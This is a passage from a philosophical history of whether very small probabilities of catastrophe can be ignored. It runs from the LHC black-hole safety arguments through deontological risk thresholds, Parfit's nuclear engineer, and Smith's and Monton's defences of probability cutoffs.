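By 2008 CERN was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the main fear was again black holes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a review by physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano that offered three successive arguments. First, the black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be harmless when made by cosmic rays but dangerous when made in a collider only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which physics suggests they can't do. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

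Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If that is right, the expected number of deaths is below 10⁻³⁰, which is small enough to dismiss without a cutoff. The difficulty is whether anyone can justify so small a probability.

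Ord and colleagues answered with elementary probability. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The disaster happens either with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The bar means "given that". A safety report can supply only P(X | A), because its authors can't allow for their own undetected mistakes. Suppose they calculate one in a billion. Suppose also that one argument in a thousand of this quality is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

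P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For the 6.5 billion people of 2008, the expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so a better calculation of the first would hardly lower the total. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would still leave a risk of one in a million.

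If anything, more than one in a thousand such arguments are mistaken. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument needs about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists have also made large mistakes when lives were at stake. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers left out a reaction of lithium-7, and a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. Some of the figures in this history have also been misreported. Horgan gives Compton's three in a million as one in three million, and Kent found in 2015 that he had doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds in his own published paper.

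The safety argument for RHIC had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

That outcome also points to the weakest part of the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Nobody knows how to measure this chance, and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would cut the total to about two in a billion. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and granted that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the safety report's is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, which they thought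 nobody should assume without a substantive argument. Their view seems too pessimistic. A mistake in the safety report would remove one reason to think the collider safe, but a disaster would still require a black hole to form, persist and grow quickly. Yet physicists' confidence that this won't happen rests partly on the same theories as the report, so it can't justify a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ either.

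Ord and colleagues argue that this doubt can raise a reported probability of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above. They think independent arguments reduce the doubt, and they praise the three layers of the LHC review for this reason. They also applied the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the best estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

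Their argument might seem to forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two chances cancel. This works for the pencil but not for the shopper whose road passes the diplomatic buildings, because one of her options is clearly more dangerous. She still needs a cutoff or some other reason to ignore the extra danger.

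The formula makes cutoffs harder to apply, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. A cutoff should be compared with P(X), but people usually have only P(X | A). Suppose someone adopts Borel's terrestrial limit of 10⁻¹⁵ and thinks one safety argument in a thousand is flawed. However small the calculated risk, she may ignore the disaster only if its chance given a flawed argument is below 10⁻¹². The same reasoning applies to any estimate that rests on an argument, including estimates of extinction from AI. With a cutoff of one in a million, the requirement is much weaker, and the chance given a flawed argument only has to be just under one in a thousand.

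## 1974–2008: moral philosophers on small risks of killing

Some moral philosophers are absolutists, who hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the balance of good and harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Immanuel Kant, who held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that nobody may knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit.

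An absolute rule against killing innocent people is clear enough for someone who knows what her act will do. But a commuter can't rule out running over a child, and a cook can't rule out poisoning a guest. An absolutist therefore has to say how likely an act must be to kill an innocent person before the rule forbids it.

### Any chance, or only certainty

If a rule against killing forbids any action with a nonzero chance of causing a death, it forbids driving, cooking and almost everything else. Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), pictured people so afraid of raising their chance of killing someone that they stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move" (quoted in Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*). Strictly, the rule would forbid even that, since a person in a corner could infect someone by breathing. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this difficulty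 by its common name, the Paralysis Problem.

If the rule instead forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing. Even someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station can't be certain that it will go off.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself. Tenenbaum (2017) reports in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that Nozick considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its seriousness and forbidding the act if the result exceeds a fixed limit. Nozick objected that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit would have to be low enough to forbid that theft. But almost anyone would rather lose a penny than face a one in a million chance of death, so the same limit would forbid nearly every risky act.

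An absolutist might try to keep expected value and simply make killing infinitely bad. If an act has a probability p of killing an innocent person, then

EV = p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × benefit = −∞

for every p above zero. Driving carefully to work would be exactly as bad as shooting a colleague on arrival. Barrington describes another approach, which gives the duty strict priority. People first pick the act with the lowest chance of killing, and consider other benefits only to break ties. An ambulance driver would then have to stay in the garage if leaving it raised her chance of killing a pedestrian from one in a trillion to one in a billion, however many patients were waiting.

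### A probability below which the rule does not apply

The natural repair is a cutoff, and one of Tenenbaum's cases shows its appeal. A driver is taking food to a famine and may arrive too late unless he crosses farmland where children play. His cab is too high for him to see them. In July, when the children are on holiday, he should not cross. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, it seems that he should, although he can't be certain that no child is there. (Tenenbaum himself explains the case without a cutoff. He thinks that a change in the risk can change what kind of act the driver performs.)

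In the version Huemer describes, an act whose chance of killing an innocent person is above the cutoff is wrong whatever its benefits. Below the cutoff, the act may be permissible if its benefits are large enough. This cutoff is weaker than those in earlier sections. Buffon treated a chance below his cutoff as zero, but here the possible death still counts against the act. With a cutoff of 5%, a driver whose trip has a one in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian may go if the trip is worth that risk, but she should still prefer an equally good route with a smaller risk.

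It is hard to say where the cutoff should be. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from absolutism. He imagines that he has a ticket for this afternoon's game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He ranks keeping a promise above any pleasure and breaking one below any disappointment. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so choosing the game would be irrational. At 49% the argument fails, because going to the game gives him a 51% chance of a good afternoon with no promise broken, while helping gives him only a 49% chance of anything as good.

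So the argument yields a cutoff of 50%, at least in simple cases. Tarsney admits that this is far too lax for serious wrongs, since no judge should convict a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents the 50% cutoff as the minimum caution an absolutist must show and allows stricter rules. But the argument gives no reason to set the cutoff at 5%, let alone at one in a million.

### Parfit's nuclear engineer

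A cutoff on the probability that an act kills leaves out how many people it would kill, which Derek Parfit thought a serious omission. In the chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics, he argued that nobody should ignore a small chance if the outcome would affect very many people or if people will take the chance very many times.

Parfit (1981) had already set out the main example. He granted that worrying about a one in a million chance of causing a single death may be irrational. But he asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people, and most of us believe that she would not. The expected deaths are

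1/1,000,000 × 1 = 0.000001

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

The engineer's risk is a million times worse, although the probability is the same. Daniel Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would set both risks to zero.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a reactor has 1,000 components, each with a one in a million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a disaster. A country with 100 such reactors takes this chance 100,000 times a day. The probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, within ten days and about 95% within thirty. An engineer who ignored each component's risk because it was so small would be ignoring a disaster that is nearly certain within a month.

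Parfit used the same reasoning about benefits. He argued that a benevolent person often has reason to vote, even though one vote will almost certainly not decide the election. If a vote has one chance in 100 million of electing the better candidate, and 200 million people would gain B on average, the expected gain is 2B. Voting is then worthwhile if B is more than half the burden of going to the polls.

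Someone who favors a fixed cutoff could lower it below one in a million. The same problem would arise again, because a one in a billion chance of killing a billion people also means one expected death. She could instead accept that the engineer may ignore the risk. Parfit has no proof that this is wrong, only the fact that hardly anyone believes it, but it is reasonable to expect an argument from someone who thinks an engineer may ignore a small chance of killing a million people.

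Parfit's principle, though, helps Pascal's mugger if it is applied without limit, because the mugger can always name a larger number. Parfit's examples avoid this problem because reactors can kill only people who exist. With 8 billion people alive, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of killing everybody means eight millionths of an expected death, which gives an engineer hardly more reason to worry than Parfit's one in a million chance of killing one person. This limit on the number of deaths disappears if the people who would have lived later also count.

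Parfit may also have conceded too much about the risk of killing one person. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is worth $10. That justifies a moment's thought, and certainly justifies choosing the safer of two equally priced parts.

Shrader-Frechette (1985), in *Technological risk and small probabilities*, criticised what she called the probability-threshold position, on which society should ignore any hazard whose average annual probability of killing a person is below one in a million. She contrasted it with the views that no risk is acceptable and that risks should receive different weights. She focused on the threshold because it underlay most public policy on acceptable risk, especially in the United States, and she examined the arguments for it, including one that the economist Kenneth Arrow drew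 from decision theory.

In a country of 238 million people, roughly the US population in 1985, a hazard just below that threshold kills nearly 240 people a year. Averaging can also hide a large risk to a small group. If a factory kills 200 of the 10,000 people living near it each year and nobody else, its neighbors face a 2% annual risk of death. Averaged over the whole country, the risk is about 0.8 in a million, so a regulator following the rule would ignore the factory. The rule needs at least to use the risk to the people most exposed, and even then regulators would ignore hazards that kill hundreds of people if the risk were spread across enough of the population.

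In a later article, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore acts with imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but found his three main arguments for this highly questionable. That dispute concerns harms too slight for anyone to notice, such as a tiny increase in pain. It does not apply to the case of the nuclear engineer, because the deaths she risks would be noticeable.

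### Two skiers

Parfit needed many repetitions to turn a small chance into a large one. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a prohibition with a cutoff runs into trouble after only two acts. (This is Michael Smith, not Nicholas or Martin.)

In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. The marksman's moral theory requires him to kill anyone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. He can't tell whether either skier is endangering people deliberately.

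Suppose the theory requires 95% confidence that a skier is guilty. The marksman is 96% confident about each, and the guilt of one has no bearing on the guilt of the other. He should therefore shoot the first skier, and he should shoot the second. But his confidence that both are guilty is only

0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

or about 92%. Shooting both carries a chance of almost 8% of killing an innocent person, and the theory allows only 5%. So he may perform either act but not the pair.

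Huemer argues that this violates the very plausible principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle needs the words "whether or not" because one act can change the effect of the other. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, it is right to cut the red wire only if you don't cut the blue one. The skiers are different, because shooting one does not change what happens when the marksman shoots the other.

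A higher standard for each act doesn't solve the problem. If the marksman is 99.9% confident that each skier is guilty, his confidence that all the skiers he shot were guilty falls below 95% with the 52nd shot. Lee-Stronach proves a more general result about absolute rules that allow some risks, forbid others, and judge each act by its own risk alone, whatever the alternatives. Any such rule will sometimes judge the same acts differently one by one and together, even if it limits expected harm instead of probability. He thinks absolutists can avoid this problem by making the verdict depend on the alternatives as well.

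One reply, which Huemer attributes roughly to Patrick Hawley, is that the acts are not morally independent. Once the marksman has shot one skier, he has used up most of the risk he may take, so he must spare the other. But then the ten people in the second skier's path die because the marksman happened to deal with the first skier sooner, although the case for saving them was just as strong.

The reply is less plausible when applied to a court system. Suppose the limit on the chance of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. Although this standard is stricter than any real court's, a million convictions would still include about 50 innocent people, so a limit on the state's total risk would require it to stop holding trials. If the limit instead applies to each juror separately, a juror who once voted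 to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% confidence in her next trial, while a new juror beside her would need only 95%.

### Judging the risk person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the cutoff by arguing that each skier can object only to their own risk. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent and killed, even if the marksman shoots both. Since neither skier's risk exceeds 5%, they conclude that he may shoot both, with one bullet or two.

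This solves the original case and also explains why courts may keep operating. A court system will almost certainly punish some innocent people each year, but each innocent person has only a small chance of being among them. Huemer points out that the solution is incomplete, because two acts may endanger the same person. If each has an independent 4% chance of wrongly killing her, together they raise her risk to almost 8%, and again two acts that are permitted separately are forbidden together. He grants that such cases are rarer.

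His main objection is that the solution ignores how many people die. He imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it with any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. The cutoff is 10%, and it applies to each innocent person separately.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
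| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Allowed if it does enough good |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Allowed if it does enough good |

If the soldier can't bomb the building, he must destroy a city rather than take a 10.1% chance of killing one civilian. Nobody would accept that. Adding a limit on the expected number of innocent deaths would bring back the skiers' problem, because two acts each just below the limit would together exceed it.

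The same weakness affects the opening case of the 8 billion people. Each person's risk is far below 5%, so a person-by-person prohibition does not forbid the act, although it will kill about 800 of them. This matters less if those deaths still count as costs, because the act must then do enough good to outweigh them. But if the chooser also treats each small risk as zero, the deaths count neither as wrongs nor as costs.

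Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately rather than the pair together, which also lets the marksman shoot both skiers. Jackson and Smith had already objected that a good enough marksman could hit both with one bullet, a single act with an 8% chance of killing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices, since he could have spared either skier. But if the one bullet is the only way to stop them, he has a single choice and must let twenty people die. So whether he may fire that bullet depends on whether he could have shot the skiers separately, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive.

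Tarsney thinks absolutists must accept something at least as odd somewhere. Most people would let someone run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If a thousand people each do this, they save 10,000 lives and are 99.996% likely to kill somebody. It is hard to see why one person couldn't take the same thousand risks herself, or take them all by pressing one button. If she could, it is hard to see why she couldn't press a button that is certain to kill exactly ten people and save 10,000, which an absolutist can't allow.

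Huemer concludes that the prohibition should have a large but finite weight. If W is the weight against killing someone known to be innocent, a probability p of killing an innocent person counts p × W against an act. Each shot at a skier then counts 0.04W and the two together count 0.08W, but the lives saved also double, so if either shot is worth taking, both are. This view needs no cutoff, but it implies that the marksman would be permitted to shoot a skier he knew to be innocent if enough lives were at stake.

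## 2007–2019: Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defend ignoring tiny probabilities

If the prohibition on killing has finite weight, as Huemer holds, we can multiply that weight by the probability of killing. A small chance of killing an innocent person then counts a little against an act, just as a small chance of saving someone counts a little for it. But anyone who multiplies like this, and sees no upper limit to the good or harm an act might do, has to pay Pascal's mugger. Yudkowsky's 2007 story and Bostrom's 2009 story revived an old dispute about how much to pay for a gambling game by showing that the same problem can arise when a stranger makes a wild promise.

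Yudkowsky also posed the problem as a choice about one's own death. In his *lifespan dilemma* on LessWrong, based on an argument by Wei Dai, a person starts with a probable life of astronomical length and can make a long series of trades like the devil's offers. Someone who accepts them all faces almost certain death, with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of an unimaginably longer life.

Two philosophers later defended Nicolaus Bernoulli's answer. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that a rational person must ignore them.

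### Smith and the Pasadena game

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, was trying to solve a harder puzzle than the St Petersburg game. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n and n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars. If n is even, she pays 2ⁿ/n dollars. The expected value is

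EV = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

These terms add up to about $0.69 in the order of the tosses, but to about $0.35 if we add one positive term, then two negative ones, then one positive one and so on. Other orders give any total, or none. Nover and Hájek, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, imagine that someone writes each payoff on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. This surely doesn't change the game, so we have no special reason to add the terms in the order of the tosses. The Pasadena game therefore has no expected value, unlike the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite.

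Smith's method, which he calls Truncation, drops outcomes with probabilities below a small cutoff and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, thirteen outcomes remain and the Pasadena game is worth about $0.73. The order in which we add the terms no longer matters, because a finite sum is the same in any order.

The price still depends slightly on the cutoff. The game is worth about $0.75 with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 and about $0.65 with a cutoff of 1 in 2,000. So two people who agree about every prize and probability could rationally pay different amounts. Orthodox theory rules this out because it assumes that a gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities fully determine its value. Smith calls this assumption evaluative compositionality and gives it up, though only to a limited extent. This seems a small concession for the Pasadena game, which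 would otherwise have no price.

### A cutoff for every lottery

Smith bases the method on a principle he calls Rationally Negligible Probabilities. On this principle, for every lottery in every decision problem an agent faces, there is some ε > 0 such that she can ignore any outcome of that lottery with probability below ε and still decide fully rationally.

Smith's principle permits agents to ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't require it. Its wording, "for every lottery there is some ε", allows a different cutoff for each lottery. Suppose half a million independent events each have a one in a million chance of happening. Someone with a fixed cutoff of 1 in 100,000 could ignore them all, although the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. Smith's agent may need a much lower cutoff here. The agent can also lower the cutoff for a shuffled pack of cards. Each possible order has a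 probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, far below even Borel's cosmic limit, so any of the historical cutoffs would have us ignore every order.

But this flexibility leaves the principle with very little content. For any lottery with a finite number of possible outcomes, ε can be smaller than the probability of the least likely one. The agent then ignores nothing, yet the principle still holds. Read literally, the principle makes a difference only when there are infinitely many outcomes, as in the St Petersburg and Pasadena games. An act that endangers 8 billion people has a finite number of possible death tolls, so the principle does not justify ignoring any of them.

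Smith defends ignoring tiny probabilities by arguing that no practical norm can demand infinite precision. If a customer orders a shelf 80 centimetres long, a carpenter who cuts it a hair's breadth too long has still done what the customer asked. Every instruction that mentions an exact quantity comes with some tolerance, even if nobody states it. Smith says the same must be true of decision theory's norm to ignore outcomes whose probability is zero. Since no probability is less than zero, the tolerance extends only upwards, so a person who ignores outcomes with a probability between zero and some small threshold ε still follows the norm.

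This would apply to finite lotteries as well as infinite ones, and it might make ε large enough to matter. But how much error is tolerable depends on what the error would do. An error of a millimetre doesn't matter in a shelf but would ruin a piston. If an outcome has value v, leaving out a chance ε of it changes the expected value by about ε × v. Suppose an error of a thousandth of an expected death is tolerable. A chance of killing one person is then negligible below 1 in 1,000, but a chance of killing 8 billion is negligible only below about 1 in 8 trillion. In the St Petersburg game no ε is small enough, because the tosses it leaves out always have infinite total expected value. So the shelf analogy supports a cutoff that shrinks as the stakes rise, but it supports no cutoff at all in the St Petersburg game, which is the kind of case Smith needed it for.

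He could reply that the tolerance applies to the norm about probabilities, not to the total. That would be more convincing if the norm had an independent justification. In orthodox theory, a person ignores an outcome of probability zero because zero times any finite value is zero, so the theory needs no separate norm.

Hájek criticised Smith's proposal in the same issue of *Mind*, discussing small probabilities and tolerance in practical norms, as well as idealisation (describing agents who never miscalculate). Tolerances make sense for carpenters because nobody can cut a perfect length. It is less clear why they should apply to an ideal agent who can be exact without effort. Even an ordinary person can be exact about the St Petersburg game, since she knows every probability in it and the sum takes one line. Hájek had more reason than most to resist a cutoff, because he and Nover had argued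 in 2006 that it is worth paying any finite amount to play the game. They reasoned that the full game is worth at least as much as any version that stops after a fixed number of tosses.

Permitting people to ignore tiny probabilities also does little to prevent the behavior that made the game a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who accepts Smith's principle could still take every possible toss into account and pay a fortune to play without violating it.

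### An endless series of choices

In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs argued that the principle has an untenable implication when combined with Weak Consistency, another principle that Smith accepts. Together, they would sometimes lead a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

A simple game shows how that could happen. In round n, a player may accept a 1/n chance of death in return for a small prize. The prize is a penny in the first round and halves each time, so all the prizes together come to less than two pence. Suppose she ignores any chance below one in a million. She sits out the first million rounds. From then on every risk is below her cutoff and every prize is worth something, so she plays. Her chance of still being alive after round N is

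1,000,000 / N

which is 1 in 1,000 after a billion rounds and one in a million after a trillion. If she never stops, she is certain to die, and all she gets for it is a minute fraction of a penny. A lower cutoff only makes her start later. With a cutoff of 1 in a quadrillion, she begins after a quadrillion rounds and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the first quintillion.

Smith's first principle alone doesn't commit him to this, because it lets the cutoff change from one lottery to the next. The player could keep lowering hers and never treat any round as safe. Isaacs therefore needs a second principle that links the cutoffs for different lotteries.

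Smith answered later that year in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities*. He asked whether his view has the implication, which depends on whether an infinite set of choices is a legitimate decision problem. He also argued that the implication would not be undesirable even if his view had it.

There is independent support for suspicion of endless series. Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, tell a story in which someone who takes the greatest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than someone who takes the least. Banknotes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on will show how this can happen. In each round a player either takes one note, or takes ten and burns the lowest-numbered note she holds. Ten notes less one is better than one note, so she always takes ten. But round 1 burns note 1, round 2 burns note 2, and after all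 the rounds she has nothing, while a player who took one note each time has infinitely many. Neither player ignored any probability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, used six such puzzles to argue that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss.)

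This is a reasonable defence of Smith, because he can always choose a lower cutoff when the series is finite, but it does not help someone with a fixed cutoff. In the game with the shrinking prizes, a player who always ignores one-in-a-million chances is almost certain to die within a billion rounds, which is a large but finite number.

### Monton's argument from living only once

Monton thinks that people should ignore very small probabilities, not merely that they may. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he starts from the complaint that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations end up, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". His remedy is to set very small probabilities to zero, which he named Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli.

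Monton's reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is that you live only once. If a gamble would take thousands of lifetimes to pay off, its good average result doesn't help you. A policy that does well only in the long run may make it very likely that your one life goes badly.

Suppose that someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a St Petersburg game that stops after 999 tosses. If the first head comes on toss n, she receives 2ⁿ days, and if no head comes, she receives nothing. Each toss adds one day to the expected prize, so the prize is worth 999 days, exactly what she stakes. Expected value therefore gives her no reason to refuse. With the one day she kept, these are her prospects:

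| First head | Days she then has | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st toss | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2nd toss | 5 | 1/4 |
| 3rd toss | 9 | 1/8 |
| 4th to 9th toss | 17 to 513 | about 12% |
| 10th toss or later | 1,025 or more | about 0.2% |

She has a 7 in 8 chance of having fewer than 10 days to live, and about a 1 in 512 chance of gaining any time. If the game allowed one more toss, she would have to play to maximize expected value.

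Almost all of the prize's expected value comes from outcomes that almost certainly will not happen. The first nineteen tosses, with chances down to about 1 in 500,000, contribute 19 days. The other 980 days come from tosses that are each less likely than one in a million. Pruss (2023) makes a similar point with a game that someone must undergo a decade of torture to play. He says the oddity doesn't depend on infinity, because some version with a fixed maximum number of tosses has enough expected value to outweigh the torture. He takes this to support Monton.

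Nearly everyone would refuse to stake the 999 days, and I know of no good reason to call that refusal a mistake.

 

Her refusal does not yet show that tiny chances count for nothing, because she may care less about each extra day the more days she has. If the value of a life rose with the square root of its length, the whole gamble would be worth about 7 days for certain, and she would keep her 1,000 days without ignoring any probability. Monton's argument depends on a person who values every added day as much as the last. A bigger prize would defeat the square-root explanation. An upper limit on value could still explain why she refuses bigger prizes, but it brings the trouble Kosonen found with saving very large numbers of people. So the example is strongest as one part of a larger case against the alternatives.

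### One in 2 quadrillion

Monton reached his own cutoff, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, by thinking about coin tosses. It is close to the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. Someone who tossed a coin every second would wait about 143 million years, on average, to see such a run, so it is understandable to live as if one will never see it. Other people may reasonably choose different cutoffs, which raises the worry that any such number is arbitrary.

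Monton's cutoff is far smaller than Buffon's or Borel's human limit, and too small for the argument about one life. It keeps the first fifty tosses of the St Petersburg game, which makes the game worth 50 days. Suppose the gambler has only 51 days left and can stake 50 of them. By Monton's rule, the game is worth exactly what she stakes, so she has no reason to refuse. Yet if she plays, she has a 7 in 8 chance of ending up with fewer than 10 days to live, and a 31 in 32 chance of losing time.

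With a larger cutoff, the same problem arises at smaller stakes. Buffon's cutoff keeps thirteen tosses, so it lets someone with 14 days stake 13 of them at the same odds. The gambler is likely to be ruined because the game will probably end within the first few tosses, and no cutoff would remove outcomes with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. She needs a rule that gives more weight to probable losses and less to improbable gains.

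The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as an alternative to a cutoff. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of the chance of getting at least that much. One of the versions she discusses squares the chance. The St Petersburg game pays at least 2 days for certain, 2 more with a chance of 1/2, 4 more with a chance of 1/4, and so on. Its value is therefore

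2 + 2 × (1/2)² + 4 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² + … = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3 days

On Buchak's account, a gambler with 51 days would refuse to stake 50, and one with 1,000 would refuse to stake 999. The account explains these refusals better than Monton's cutoff does, without setting any probability to zero. But it doesn't remove the paradox, because prizes that quadruple at each toss make the game's value infinite again. Buchak therefore also has to treat some probabilities as too small to matter. A cutoff seems useful as a last resort against unlimited prizes, but ordinary caution explains most of the gambler's reluctance.

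A fixed cutoff also has a problem that Smith's variable cutoff avoids. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to a very large N. Only one result loses money, so the game is clearly worth playing. But if N is large enough, every result has a probability below the cutoff, and someone who ignores such results has nothing left to compare. Pruss accepts Monton's idea and amends the rule.

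### Other people's lives

Monton's argument assumes that one life contains no long run, so its strength should depend on how many chances a life contains. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post about Pascal's mugging, gives the example of someone who accepts one offer every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion offers. If each had a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off, the chance that none did would be 0.999999999998. For this person, events with chances much smaller than about 1 in 2 billion will probably never happen. Monton's cutoff is a million times smaller still, which leaves a wide safety margin.

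If 8 billion people each took a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance every second for 60 years, the event would happen about 7,600 times. That is once every few days, even though no individual would have any practical reason to expect it to happen to them.

So the argument does not carry over to an act that gives each of 8 billion people a one in 10 million chance of death. Exposing that many people creates the long run that the gambler lacked. If the gambler was justified in ignoring small chances because there was no long run, that justification does not apply to the person who performs the act.

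Driving has the same structure, but with many people acting instead of one. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, points out that no single driver is very likely to kill anyone, although drivers in the United States together kill tens of thousands of people a year. If 200 billion car trips kill 40,000 people, each trip carries an average 1 in 5 million chance of a death. If every driver ignored risks below Borel's human limit, none of them would take any of the 40,000 deaths into account.

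Mintz-Woo also offers a moral reason for what he calls "probability discounting", the orthodox procedure of multiplying an effect's weight by its probability. Someone who calls in sick is responsible for the extra work her colleagues must do, but less so for the dinner that one of them misses, because she could hardly foresee it. On his view, blame shrinks as the probability does. This gives each driver a small share of responsibility for a small risk, which is enough to make her slow down near a school. It gives no reason to drop that share to zero below a particular probability.

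A defender of Monton might object that moral choices, too, come one at a time, and that a person can't be sure her good deeds will average out. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, answers that we should think about the larger series to which each decision belongs. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we consistently choose the option with the highest expected moral value throughout the series. That is persuasive for vaccines and road safety, where a planner makes many decisions and each affects many people. It is weaker for the chances Monton has in mind, which are so remote that almost certainly none of them will come up in the whole series.

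The hardest case is a danger that would strike everyone at once, such as the device with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone on Earth. There is no long run across people, since either all of them die or none do, and humanity also lives only once. A story by Kosonen seems to extend Monton's reasoning to this scale. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. Heads brings a vast number of happy planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, up to about 20 million times, until the coin lands heads or someone declines. The chance that it ever lands heads is far smaller than one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). Pascal maximises expected value, so he accepts, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

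Anyone with a cutoff would rightly decline on humanity's behalf. But in this story, ignoring the tiny chance means passing up a possible good to protect people from a near-certain harm. Ignoring the device's tiny chance of death exposes people to that danger for a small, sure benefit. Monton's argument is against giving up nearly everything for a very unlikely prize, so it would apply to the device only if taking the danger seriously also meant giving up nearly everything.

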